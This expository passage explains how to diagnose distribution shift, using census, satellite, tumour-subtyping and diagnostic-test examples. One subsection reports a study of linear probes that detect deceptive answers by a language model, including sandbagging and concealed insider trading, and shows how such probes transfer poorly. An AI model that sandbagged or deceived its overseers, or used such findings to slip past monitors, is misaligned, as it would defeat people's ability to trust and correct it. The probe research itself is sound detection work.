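Once researchers have target labels, they can work out which kind of shift made a model less accurate. The labels come too late for unsupervised adaptation, but the results show which shifts are common in practice.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the difference between a model's source and target error into a part due to inputs and a part due to p(y|x). Since p(y|x) is undefined where a domain has no inputs, they compare the domains on a shared distribution,

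q(x) ∝ p_s(x) p_t(x) / (p_s(x) + p_t(x)),

which is high where both domains have many inputs and zero where either has none. Let r_s(x) be the model's error rate at input x when labels follow the source's p(y|x), and r_t(x) the rate when they follow the target's. Then

R_t − R_s = (E_q[r_s] − E_s[r_s]) + E_q[r_t − r_s] + (E_t[r_t] − E_q[r_t]).

The middle term measures the effect of changing p(y|x) while the input distribution stays fixed. The other two terms come from changes in the input distribution alone. E_q[r_s] − E_s[r_s] is large when the inputs common to both domains are harder than typical source inputs. E_t[r_t] − E_q[r_t] is large when the model does badly on inputs that are frequent in the target but rare or absent in the source.

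Nobody can sample from q directly, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two domains apart. When the two samples are the same size, they weight each source example by its estimated probability of coming from the target, and each target example by its estimated probability of coming from the source. These weights lie between 0 and 1, so a few examples are less likely to dominate the average than if the weights were the ratio p_t(x)/p_s(x). The method needs labelled target examples, but fewer than training a new model would.

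The diagnostic test from the section on reweighting illustrates the two parts. A rule that classifies every patient as healthy has an error rate of 10 per cent in the source, 14.5 per cent after the covariate shift and 30 per cent after the prior shift.

| Kind of shift | Increase in error (points) | Due to inputs | Due to p(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Prior shift | 20 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

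Two thirds of the damage from the prior shift counts as a change in p(y|x), although unlabelled target inputs are enough to correct it. Adaptation may therefore still work when the p(y|x) part is large. Cai and colleagues point out that the same formula works with the label y in place of x. In the example, it then attributes all 20 points to class proportions and none to a change within the classes.

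### Three employment predictions

Cai and colleagues tried the method on 2018 US census data, using random forests to predict whether a person has a job. They constructed the shifts themselves, so they knew the correct answer. The table gives the increase in error in percentage points, with standard errors of at most about 1.3.

| Source and target | Harder mix of shared inputs | Change in p(y\|x) | Inputs rare or absent in the source |
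|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| People aged up to 25 to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Mostly people aged up to 25 to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

People in Maryland tend to be better educated than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. When education is missing from the data, people with the same recorded features have different chances of being employed in the two states. A model trained on West Virginia data without education predicted employment with 70 per cent accuracy in West Virginia and 61 per cent in Maryland. Retraining it with education included raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70 per cent, still using only West Virginia data.

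The model trained only on young people had 66 per cent accuracy on the general population, and a model trained on all ages had 73 per cent. The figure of 0.0 for p(y|x) applies only to people aged 25 or under, because the shared distribution contains nobody older. The source data provide no information about older people, so counting the 17.2 points as an input shift is a convention.

When the source over-represented young people, reweighting it raised target accuracy from 69 to 80 per cent. The gain is surprisingly large, given that the model trained on all ages in the other experiment reached only 73 per cent. But theory does predict an improvement under covariate shift when the source covers the target.

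### What alignment did to satellite images

Cai and colleagues also used the method to find out why DANN did no better than the source-only model at classifying land use from satellite images, a WILDS task. The source images date from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later. This time they split the loss using each network's own features z instead of the raw images.

| Model | Loss due to p(z) | Loss due to p(y\|z) |
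|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 7.4 points | 0.0 points |
| DANN | 1.7 points | 5.3 points |

As intended, DANN removed most of the loss due to a changed distribution of features. But the relation between features and labels, which had been stable across domains in the source-only network, differed between domains in DANN, and the total loss was almost the same. This result, measured on real images, is an example of alignment replacing covariate shift with concept shift, a risk identified in the theory of alignment. The comparison covers only one pair of networks on one dataset, so it cannot show how often alignment fails for this reason.

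### Tables: mostly changes in p(y|x)

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the decomposition on a much larger scale. They used five tabular datasets, three from the US census and two on traffic, and analysed 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Changes in p(y|x) accounted for more than half of the loss in 87 per cent of the pairs (80 per cent according to their introduction), and for more than 60 per cent of the loss in 70 per cent of the pairs.

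They then studied seven pairs in detail, training 22 kinds of model with 200 settings each. The last column of the table shows how well a model's source accuracy predicted its target accuracy, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.

| Task | Source and target | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to p(y\|x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
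| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly young to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

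The researchers created the last shift by resampling, because they found few natural cases in which the inputs were mainly responsible for the loss. The models that did best on the source also tended to do best on the target when the inputs caused most of the loss, but source accuracy was a poor guide when p(y|x) caused it. This matters for unsupervised adaptation, where users often have only source accuracy for choosing a model. A later version of the paper, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, adds that methods designed to be robust to shift were no better than ordinary ones.

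In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to 7,650 pairs, using every ordered pair of 51 state-level areas for each of the three census tasks. They too found that the losses between states came mainly from changes in p(y|x), but gave no overall percentage.

These figures describe shifts between places, and they partly reflect how the cases were chosen, since the 169 pairs include only those with large drops in performance. Liu, Wang and colleagues also examined popular benchmarks that train on one demographic group and test on another, such as white men and non-white women. In these benchmarks, a model trained on the source did nearly as well on the target as the best model trained on the target, so p(y|x) had changed little.

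### The missing-variable explanation

Both teams think p(y|x) changes so often in tables because the tables leave out important variables. If c is a missing variable, then

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|x,c) p(c|x).

Even if p(y|x,c) is the same everywhere, p(y|x) changes when the share of people with each value of the unrecorded variable c differs among people with the same recorded inputs x. Suppose c is whether someone has a degree and, among people with the same x in both states, 70 per cent of those with a degree and 40 per cent of those without one have a job. If 20 per cent of these people have degrees in one state, 46 per cent are employed there. If half have degrees in the other state, 55 per cent are employed, so the best prediction changes from "unemployed" to "employed".

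Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect that unrecorded economic and political conditions change the relation between the inputs and income across domains. To find where it changed, they trained one model per domain on the shared distribution and searched for the groups on which the models' predictions differed most. Between California and Puerto Rico, these were college-educated people working in management, business and education. *When Shift Happens: Confounding Is to Blame* (2025) gives the same explanation in statistical terms, since a confounder is a variable, often unrecorded, that affects both the inputs and the label.

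Zeng and colleagues tried to make up for missing variables with the general knowledge in a language model. They wrote each row of a table as text ("The [feature name] is [value]"), used the model to convert the text into 4,096 numbers, and trained a small network on those numbers. Leaving out pairs where the best method led by one point or less, this approach beat every method that used the original table in 85 per cent of pairs for income and 78 per cent for moving house, but only 45 per cent for public health insurance.

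Retraining the network on 32 labelled target examples raised the last figure to 56 per cent. On public health insurance, those labels improved the F1 score (averaged over the two classes) by 1.2 points across all pairs, but by 5.4 points across the 500 pairs with the largest p(y|x) shifts, which in theory cannot be corrected using inputs alone.

Zeng and colleagues also gave the network a Wikipedia description of each state's economy, with mixed results. One likely reason is that each network was trained on a single source state. The description was the same for every training example, so the network could not learn how differences between state economies affect the label.

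### Images, and a benchmark that points the other way

Both teams expect that in images, unlike in tables, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same, because a photograph usually contains everything a person needs to label it. This is plausible for everyday objects, but neither team measured it. The source-only network for satellite images fits the claim, since none of its loss came from p(y|z). The claim need not hold in medicine, where hospitals may define a disease differently (see the chest X-rays in the previous section).

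The main opposing evidence for tabular data comes from Gardner, Popović and Schmidt's *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). They tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, such as predicting hospital readmission for patients admitted by a different route, or loan repayment for borrowers in a different risk category. The loss of accuracy rose with the change in class proportions, with a correlation of about 0.7. The four tasks with the largest changes in class proportions also had the four largest losses, from 11 to 34 points. Neither covariate shift nor concept shift was clearly related to the loss. In an exploratory analysis, changes in the models' predictions closely followed changes in p(x), so Gardner and colleagues suggest that covariate shift may explain most of the loss that changes in class proportions do not.

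The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Class proportions and p(y|x) can change together, because p(y) can change only if p(x) or p(y|x) does. In the diagnostic test, the decomposition by inputs attributed two thirds of a pure prior shift to p(y|x). Some of the p(y|x) shifts between states may therefore be changes in class proportions, which a learner could correct with prior-shift methods. Liu, Wang and colleagues did not report the decomposition by label that would show how many.

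Gardner and colleagues found that methods meant to be robust to changed class proportions did not close the gap. But those methods received no target data, so the experiment did not test estimators that use unlabelled target inputs.

Gardner and colleagues also report a strong relation between source and target accuracy, which Liu, Wang and colleagues say does not hold when p(y|x) changes. The two teams made different comparisons. Gardner and colleagues pooled all 15 tasks, and a task that is easy in the source is usually fairly easy in the target. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared models within a single source-target pair, which is the comparison that matters for choosing a model.

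### The answer depends on the recorded inputs

Whether two populations differ by covariate or concept shift depends on the features used to describe them. Between West Virginia and Maryland, the loss was mostly due to p(y|x) when education was missing and largely disappeared when it was included, although both analyses covered the same people and jobs. For the satellite images, the loss came entirely from inputs in one network's features and mostly from p(y|z) in the other's.

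In the extreme case, an analyst could record the state itself as an input. p(y|x) would then be the same in both domains by definition, since no input could occur in both. Every concept shift would become a covariate shift without common support, which is no easier to correct. Conversely, leaving out columns can turn a covariate shift into a concept shift. The finding that shifts in p(y|x) dominate in tabular data therefore depends on which columns census offices and traffic authorities collect.

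The result also depends on the model, because the decomposition measures how much accuracy one model loses. This loss may be small even when p(y|x) has changed a great deal. A model that ignores a feature loses no accuracy when that feature's relation to the label changes, and increases in error for some inputs can cancel decreases for others.

### Concept shift without common support

The method of Cai and colleagues fails when source and target share no inputs. Chen and Xia get around this by comparing labels at nearby inputs instead of identical ones:

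1. They compute an optimal transport plan γ between the source and target inputs, based on plain rather than squared distances. A small entropy term spreads the plan slightly and makes it unique.
2. The cost of the plan, which is mainly the average distance moved, measures covariate shift.
3. The average difference between the labels of paired points, Σ γ_ij |y_i − y'_j|, measures concept shift.

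They prove that

R_t ≤ R_s + L · (covariate shift) + M · (concept shift),

where L limits how fast the model's loss can change as the input moves, and M how fast it can change with the true label. Unlike λ in the older bounds, every quantity here can be estimated from labelled samples of both domains.

With many features, two samples from the same distribution can be far apart because the space is large. Chen and Xia therefore split each domain's sample in half, measure the distance between the halves, and use it to correct the distance between the domains.

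Their estimate of concept shift can still be too high when labels are uncertain. If the label is a coin toss in both domains, p(y|x) has not changed, but paired labels differ half the time, so the estimate is 0.5. Chen and Xia prove that this error is never negative and that the amount of label noise bounds it. Tables with missing variables have noisy labels, so the measure will tend to exaggerate concept shift in the cases where people suspect it.

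The result also depends on which points the plan pairs. In the laboratory example, the plan can move every reading up by 2, which gives a concept shift of 0, or leave the 5s in place and move the 3s to 7, which gives a concept shift of 1. With plain distances, the total distance is the same either way, so the entropy term mixes the two pairings equally and the measured concept shift is 0.5. However, the label changes completely at 5, the only reading that occurs in both laboratories.

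Chen and Xia applied the measure to data from a public competition to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure. The data had about 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. They trained a small network on the 60 families that were easiest to predict and tested it on each of the other 120. The bound was close to the actual error and rose with it. Concept shift was large, and Chen and Xia think this is why thousands of competitors had struggled to predict unseen families. The 20 numbers used to describe an enzyme probably leave out a lot, so some of the measured concept shift may be label noise or missing variables.

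They also tested two image benchmarks, using the networks' features as inputs. On PACS, which has 9,991 pictures of objects in different styles, the bound was loose but moved in the same direction as the error. This supports the bound as a whole but doesn't show that either kind of shift dominates in images.

ColoredMNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour is related to the label, and this relation differs between domains. CORAL and MMD had smaller bounds and lower target errors than the source-only model. In one domain the relation between colour and label is reversed, so a source-only model that relies on colour does worse than guessing. An alignment method could therefore lower the error there merely by learning less about colour, without finding the right features.

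### Breast tumours under two labelling standards

A shift can also cause errors when accuracy is no lower on the target than on the source. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, trained a classifier to recognise types of breast cancer from the activity of 412 genes. Its accuracy was 73.8 per cent both on held-out source patients and on 987 target patients from another collection, so there was no drop to decompose. But the source labels distinguish six types and the target labels only five. The classifier assigned the sixth type, claudin-low, to 75 of the target patients, and all 75 predictions counted as errors because the target's labelling standard does not include that type.

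The researchers compared several corrections, none of which used target labels. They also tested on a second collection of 266 patients, for which they retrained the classifier on the 369 genes available.

| Correction | Accuracy, 987 patients | Accuracy, 266 patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 63.2% |
| Removing claudin-low from the possible answers | 79.7% | 68.4% |
| Removing it and estimating class proportions by EM | 80.7% | 74.1% |
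| Estimating class proportions by EM only | 76.0% | 68.4% |

In the larger collection, the label set accounts for most of the gain. In the smaller one, which has more tumours of the basal-like type, the changed proportions contribute about as much. However, estimating the proportions can worsen results for rare types. In the larger collection, it raised accuracy by a point but lowered the average F1 score over all types, which weights rare and common types equally.

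Without information about the label set, EM estimated that 7.5 per cent of the larger collection and 7.2 per cent of the smaller one were claudin-low. The true figure under the target's standard is zero. EM assumes that only the class proportions have changed, but here the class definitions have changed too, which is concept shift. The target may well contain tumours that would be claudin-low under the source's standard but are officially labelled "basal-like" or another type, so 7.5 per cent could be roughly right by that standard. The inputs do not reveal the change in definition, just as they would not if doctors adopted a wider definition of flu.

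Liu, Min and colleagues also tried to detect missing classes automatically. The best of six detectors found exactly the right set of missing classes in 55 per cent of 720 simulated collections. Another detector reported a missing class in 87 of the 120 collections where none was missing. The researchers conclude that users should take the label set from a collection's documentation.

Their simulations suggest that dropping claudin-low has a small effect because the type is rare. Dropping luminal A, the most common type, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, compared with 1.7 for claudin-low. The worst case was a merger in which all luminal B tumours were labelled luminal A in the target. The uncorrected classifier's accuracy was still 79.4 per cent, but it could have been 12 points higher. Liu, Min and colleagues consider mergers the most common kind of disagreement between collections.

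### Deception probes

In work on detecting deception by language models, the labels keep the same meaning, unlike in the tumour data, but the features that predict them may differ. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) studies probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe to recognise deceptive answers by the open language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in role-playing scenarios, then tested it on other kinds of deception, including "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs badly, and reports that conceal insider trading.

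The table gives the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Probe | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on source, all activations | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Trained on target, 100 main directions | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Trained on source, directions chosen with target labels | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Trained on source, directions chosen by a language model | 0.88 | 0.66 |

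The 100 directions are those along which the source activations vary most. A probe trained on the target does well with them, so the activations contain the necessary information, but the source-trained probe relies on the wrong part of it. Yoo and Skapars searched for better directions by adding one at a time and keeping whichever most improved the target score. Between 8 and 15 directions were enough for a source-trained probe to nearly match one trained on the target.

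The directions that the original source probe weighted most heavily did not transfer well. Directions chosen for their importance to a target-trained probe also failed on sandbagging, where the source-trained probe did worse than guessing. This suggests that some of these directions relate to deception in opposite ways in the two domains, as under the simulated subspace shift.

Yoo and Skapars chose directions without target labels by having a language model describe each direction from the source examples at its two extremes and rate how likely it was to apply elsewhere. On insider trading, the 19 highest-rated directions closed 78 per cent of the gap between the original probe and the best choice of directions, but on sandbagging they closed only 25 per cent. On a third target, a different insider-trading test, the original probe already scored 0.87, so there was little room for improvement.

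A change in how often models deceive cannot explain the poor transfer, because the score compares deceptive answers with honest ones regardless of how common each is. The cause could be concept shift, if the same activations indicate deception in one domain and honesty in the other. It could also be covariate shift, if the target activations lie where the source has few examples and a straight boundary fitted to role-playing misclassifies them even though p(y|x) is unchanged. Yoo and Skapars tested one layer of one model with one source dataset, and did not separate the two explanations.

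## Judging the kind of shift before adapting

Unlabelled target inputs seldom show which kind of shift has occurred, so the best evidence before adaptation is usually knowledge of how the data were produced. Tests on the inputs can add to this evidence, and a few target labels can resolve questions that more unlabelled inputs cannot.

### How the data arose

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) explain how to infer the kind of shift from a medical dataset's history. They start with a simple test of causal direction. If digitally editing an image before it was labelled could have changed the label, then the image causes the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change the biopsy result, so when the labels come from biopsies, the disease causes the image. But a dermatologist who labels lesions "benign" or "suspicious" by eye might label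 an edited photograph differently. The causal direction can therefore differ for the same photographs, depending on which labels the dataset contains.

Some labels are harder to classify as causes or effects of the input. A radiologist may have relied more on a blood test than on the image, even though the diagnosis in the report looks like an effect of the image.

Castro and colleagues then ask what differs between the two datasets. They use their own names for the possible differences, which correspond roughly to the commonly used categories of shift.

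| Name in medical imaging | What differs | Examples | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | The patients' anatomy, when images cause labels | Age, diet, ethnicity | Covariate |
| Prevalence shift | The share of each class, when labels cause images | Balance of cases and controls | Prior |
| Annotation shift | How people label the same image | Grading scale, annotators' experience | Concept |
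| Manifestation shift | How a disease affects the anatomy | A milder strain | Conditional |
| Acquisition shift | How the anatomy appears in the image | Scanner, resolution, protocol | Conditional, often with concept shift |

Moving a model to a new setting can cause several kinds of shift at once. In one example from Castro and colleagues, a model is trained on brain tumour outlines that radiologists drew on scans from a powerful research scanner, mostly of older patients. A hospital then uses the model with ordinary scanners and patients of all ages. The scanner changes the images, while age changes both the shape of the brain and the mix of tumours. If the hospital's radiologists also draw outlines by a different rule, no one can detect this from the scans alone. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution to this annotation shift other than recalibrating the labels or relabelling part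 of the data.

The way a study selects patients also matters, because selection by image leaves p(y|x) unchanged and selection by label leaves p(x|y) unchanged, but selection by both can change both. The diagnostic test from the section on reweighting, used in a population where 10 per cent are ill, gives an example. If a hospital keeps records only of people who test positive or turn out to be ill, everyone in its records with a negative test is ill, compared with 1.4 per cent of those with a negative test in the population. A model trained on these records would wrongly learn that everyone with a negative test is ill, although neither the disease nor the test has changed.

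Skin cancer data have a similar problem, because doctors biopsy only lesions that look suspicious. If the decision depends on the image alone, the labels represent suspicious lesions reasonably well, but the source data contain no harmless-looking ones. If doctors also consider family history, p(y|x) in the source data may be wrong even for the lesions they include. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) simulated selective labelling of this general kind for several target hospitals. An estimator that corrected only for covariate shift overstated the model's error in every hospital, and the bias grew as selection depended more strongly on the patients' features.

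Documents can show that a hospital bought a new scanner or adopted a new grading scale. Before any target labels arrive, they are often the only evidence that the labelling rule changed, but they are much weaker evidence that nothing else did. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the right assumptions is the hard part, and that causal diagrams mainly make those assumptions easier for others to check.

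### What a change in the inputs shows

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could have come from the same distribution. One common version computes the maximum mean discrepancy between source and target, then pools the inputs, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and recomputes the discrepancy for each split. If the original discrepancy is larger than 95 per cent of the recomputed ones, p(x) has probably changed.

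A test that detects a change in the inputs does not show why they changed. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, point out that many different mappings can turn the same source inputs into the same target inputs. Testing a classifier's outputs instead of the raw inputs has the same limitation. Lipton and colleagues proposed such a test for prior shift but noted that covariate and concept shift can also trigger it. A change in the outputs implies a change in class proportions only if p(x|y) is fixed, a condition that *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) states explicitly.

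Prior shift does have a consequence that a learner can check. Because each class looks the same in both domains, the target inputs must be a mixture of the source classes:

p_t(x) = Σ_y p_t(y) p_s(x|y).

Suppose a test can come out negative, unclear or positive. The table shows the source results for each class and the results in three possible targets.

| | Negative | Unclear | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
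| Ill patients, source | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Healthy patients, source | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| All patients, target with an outbreak | 46% | 20% | 34% |
| All patients, target with a faulty machine | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| All patients, target with a new drug | 10% | 20% | 70% |

The outbreak target fits a prevalence of 40 per cent exactly. The target with the faulty machine fits no prevalence, because every mixture of the two source classes has 20 per cent unclear results. This rules out pure prior shift for the second target, but not covariate shift, since a clinic that attracted more people with unclear results would produce the same figures.

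The target with the new drug passes the check although prior shift does not hold. The drug makes healthy people test like ill people, so the results fit a prevalence of 100 per cent, even though the true figure may still be 10. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, describe this weakness and turn the check into a formal test. They reduce each input to a score, such as a classifier's output, and find the mixture of source scores closest to the target scores. They then simulate samples in which prior shift holds to measure how large a gap chance alone would produce.

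In one of their simulations, source scores centred on 0 for healthy cases and 2 for ill cases. In the target, they moved the centre for healthy cases and left both classes' scores otherwise unchanged. When the centre stayed at 0, the test gave false alarms at the intended rate of 5 per cent. It usually detected a moved centre, but did so less often near 2, where healthy target cases looked like ill source cases. Failing the test is therefore good evidence against prior shift, but passing it is only weak evidence for prior shift.

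### Automatic identification in medical images

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, use a similar idea to sort shifts into prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two:

1. They test for a change in the classifier's outputs and in general image features from a second network, which learned without labels.
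2. If either has changed, they estimate the target's class proportions on the assumption of prior shift, and resample the source to match.
3. If the image features no longer differ, they call the shift a prevalence shift. If they still differ, covariate shift is present.
4. In the second case, they call the shift mixed if the classifier's outputs differed before the resampling but not after it.

Detecting shift requires both an output test and a feature test because each misses some shifts. With 250 mammogram examinations, the output test detected 25 per cent of the changes in scanner, while tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80 per cent. The feature tests were worse than the output test at detecting changes in prevalence.

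Roschewitz and colleagues created known shifts by resampling chest X-rays, mammograms and retina images. Their method correctly identified 85 per cent of prevalence shifts with 500 images and 95 per cent with 1,000. For shifts in how images were acquired, it identified 89 per cent with 500 images (250 examinations for mammograms). It identified 85 per cent of mixed shifts with 1,000 images.

These are good results for the distinctions tested, but the method has no category for concept shift. It uses "covariate shift" for any change in the images that new class proportions cannot explain, whether or not p(y|x) has stayed the same. A new scanner may change p(y|x), and the method would still classify the shift as covariate. The paper's definition of prevalence shift adds to the confusion because it says p(y|x) is unchanged, whereas the method used to estimate prevalence assumes that p(x|y) is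 unchanged.

### Covariate or concept shift

No check like the one for prior shift can separate covariate from concept shift, because the target inputs are compatible with any p_t(y|x). Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, measure shifts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are equal. The total shift splits in two ways:

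KL(x,y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y).

Without further assumptions, we can estimate only KL(x) from unlabelled inputs. In the diagnostic example, where positive tests rise from 27 to 41 per cent, KL(x) is 0.046. The total divergence is also 0.046 if this is a covariate shift, but 0.154 if it is a prior shift. Under unrestricted concept shift, it can be any value from 0.046 upwards.

A learner can at least find out how much the choice between covariate and prior shift matters. For two classes, Tasche (2014), in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, proves that if the target inputs are a mixture of the source classes,

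covariate-shift estimate = (1 − R²) × source prevalence + R² × prior-shift estimate.

R² measures how well the inputs separate the classes in the source, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. It is 0.224 for the diagnostic test, so the estimated prevalence is 0.776 × 10 + 0.224 × 30 = 14.5 per cent, as before. With an R² of 0.95 the estimate would be 29 per cent, and choosing the wrong assumption would hardly change it. Inputs separate the classes this well in tasks such as recognising digits, but not in most diagnoses.

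### Forecasts of target accuracy

Some methods skip the question of what kind of shift has occurred and try to forecast accuracy directly. Several of the scores for choosing a model's settings have this purpose too. The Potential Adaptability Score, from *PAS*, helps users choose a source dataset and a pretrained network before they adapt anything. The network converts every image into features, and the method computes the average direction of each source class. For each target image, let d₁ be the distance to the nearest class average and d₂ the distance to the second nearest. The score is the average over all target images of

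(d₂ − d₁) / d₂.

An image at distances of 0.1 and 0.5 contributes 0.8, and an image halfway between two classes contributes 0.

Across four image benchmarks, the rank correlation between this score and average accuracy after adaptation was 0.88, compared with 0.37 for the maximum mean discrepancy. Part of the 0.88 comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks, since recognising 12 kinds of object is easier than recognising 345. A user usually has one target and several candidate sources and networks, and for single targets the correlation ranged from 0.35 for the sketches in DomainNet to 0.83 for one set of photographs. The score predicts accuracy after adaptation, not the improvement over the source-only model, so a high value does not rule out negative transfer.

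The score treats the nearest source class as the true one, so it relies on p(y|x) being roughly the same in both domains, given the network's features. It did poorly on photographs with several objects, where an image could be very close to the class of one object but was labelled as another. The score can even reach its maximum of 1 when every source label is wrong for the target. With ordinary distances, this would happen if healthy patients had blood readings of exactly 3 and ill patients exactly 5 in the source, and a second laboratory's machine swapped the two values.

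*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes average thresholded confidence, a method for estimating an existing model's accuracy on unlabeled target data. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source examples above it equals the model's source accuracy. The share of target inputs above the same threshold is the estimate of target accuracy. In the paper's experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

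Suppose a model is confident about 80 per cent of source cases and right about 95 per cent of those, but right about only 20 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 80 per cent, which matches the share of confident cases, so the threshold falls between the two groups. If the model is confident about only half of the target cases, the method estimates its accuracy at 50 per cent. Under covariate shift with the same accuracy within each group, the true figure would be 57.5 per cent. An unchanged p(y|x) therefore does not guarantee a correct estimate. The method instead assumes that, under p_t(y|x), the model is right as often as its confidence exceeds the threshold, which can hold even if p(y|x) has changed.

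Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid such assumptions. The target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine p_t(y|x) uniquely. In the diagnostic example, the same rule has different accuracies under covariate and prior shift, although the unlabelled data are identical. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume p(y|x) is unchanged.

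Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, try to reduce this dependence on the model's own confidence by also using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text. They combine the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one, and measure how well the original model agrees with the result. Across image datasets, their estimates were wrong by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for the next best method. This error is about as large as the average gain of 6 points from linear optimal transport in the benchmark by Lalou and colleagues. Errors may partly cancel when a user compares two models on the same target, but estimates this inaccurate are a poor basis for deciding whether a modest gain is real. CLIP also cannot detect that a hospital has changed its grading scale.

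### What a few target labels add

A small random sample of target labels is often more informative than any of these forecasts. Suppose a model was 90 per cent accurate on the source data and a clinic wants to know whether its accuracy has fallen to 80 per cent on the target. The clinic could label 78 target cases and raise an alarm if the model gets 13 or more wrong. It would raise a false alarm 4.5 per cent of the time if accuracy were still 90 per cent, and would detect the fall 81 per cent of the time if accuracy were 80 per cent. Detecting a fall to 85 per cent with similar reliability would require about 250 labels.

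Choosing between the adapted model and the source-only model can take even fewer labels, because only the cases on which they disagree matter. Suppose there are two classes, the models disagree on a fifth of the target cases, and the adapted model is right in three quarters of those, so adaptation has raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. The clinic could label 23 randomly chosen disagreements and use the adapted model only if it is right in at least 16. It would then choose the adapted model 80 per cent of the time. It would do so only 5 per cent of the time if the two models were equally good, and less often if adaptation had done harm.

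Labels can also help identify the kind of shift. In the diagnostic example, a third of the target patients who test positive are ill under covariate shift, and two thirds under prior shift. If the clinic examines 15 of these patients and assumes prior shift when at least 8 are ill, it will be right about 90 per cent of the time in either case, provided that one of the two assumptions holds. With more labels, the clinic no longer has to assume that one of them does. Polo and colleagues' method tests for a change in p(y|x) by replacing the target labels with random draws from an estimate of p(y|x) and checking whether the real labels indicate a larger shift. Its false-alarm rate is reliable only if that estimate is good. Labels can also show how much each change contributes to a loss of accuracy.

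When prior shift is plausible, labelled cases and unlabelled inputs from the target can be combined to estimate prevalence. Vaz and colleagues average the prevalence among the labelled target cases with the estimate from unlabelled inputs, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected squared error. In the diagnostic example, the estimate from the test results of 100 target patients has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the estimate from diagnoses of another 50 patients has one of about 6.5. The combined estimate has a standard error of just under 5. A large gap between the two estimates is a sign that prior shift does not hold.

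All this requires the clinic to choose cases at random. If it labels only the patients whom doctors refer for a biopsy, the sample has the same selection problem as the source.

Retraining a model usually takes more labels than checking one, but *When few labeled target data suffice* (Ha and Chen, 2025) shows when a small number is enough. The paper studies linear models in which the label causes the inputs and the shift changes only part of that process, such as the effect of the label on a few features. Source data and unlabelled target inputs help identify what the domains share, so the target labels only have to determine the correction. The number of labels needed then grows with the number of dimensions in which the process changed, not with the number of features. For example, a new instrument that alters 1,000 measurements in only five independent ways changes the process in five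 dimensions.

A user who does not know which part of the process changed can fine-tune from several starting points, each suited to a different kind of change, and use a small set of additional target labels to choose among the results. The number of additional labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of starting points. But Ha and Chen note that if the shift can be arbitrary, a few labels are generally not enough, even with unlimited source data and target inputs. They also exclude problems where inputs cause labels, because the target inputs then add no information about p(y|x).

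### Matching the method to the evidence

The gains in the table come from the simulations, benchmarks and worked examples in earlier sections, so they indicate rough size only. "Points" are percentage points of accuracy.

| Kind of shift | Evidence before adapting | Suitable method | Expected gain | Risk of negative transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Selection depended only on the inputs; same labelling rule; source covers the target | Reweighting by input if the model is simple; otherwise none | Up to 9 points for a straight boundary, about 0 for a flexible model | Moderate with reweighting, because a few large weights can dominate; high with alignment |
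| Prior | Known change in prevalence or selection by label; mixture check passes | Estimating class proportions and correcting the output probabilities | Grows with the change in proportions; 13 points in the diagnostic example | Low if the assumption holds; high if the shift is really covariate, or with alignment |
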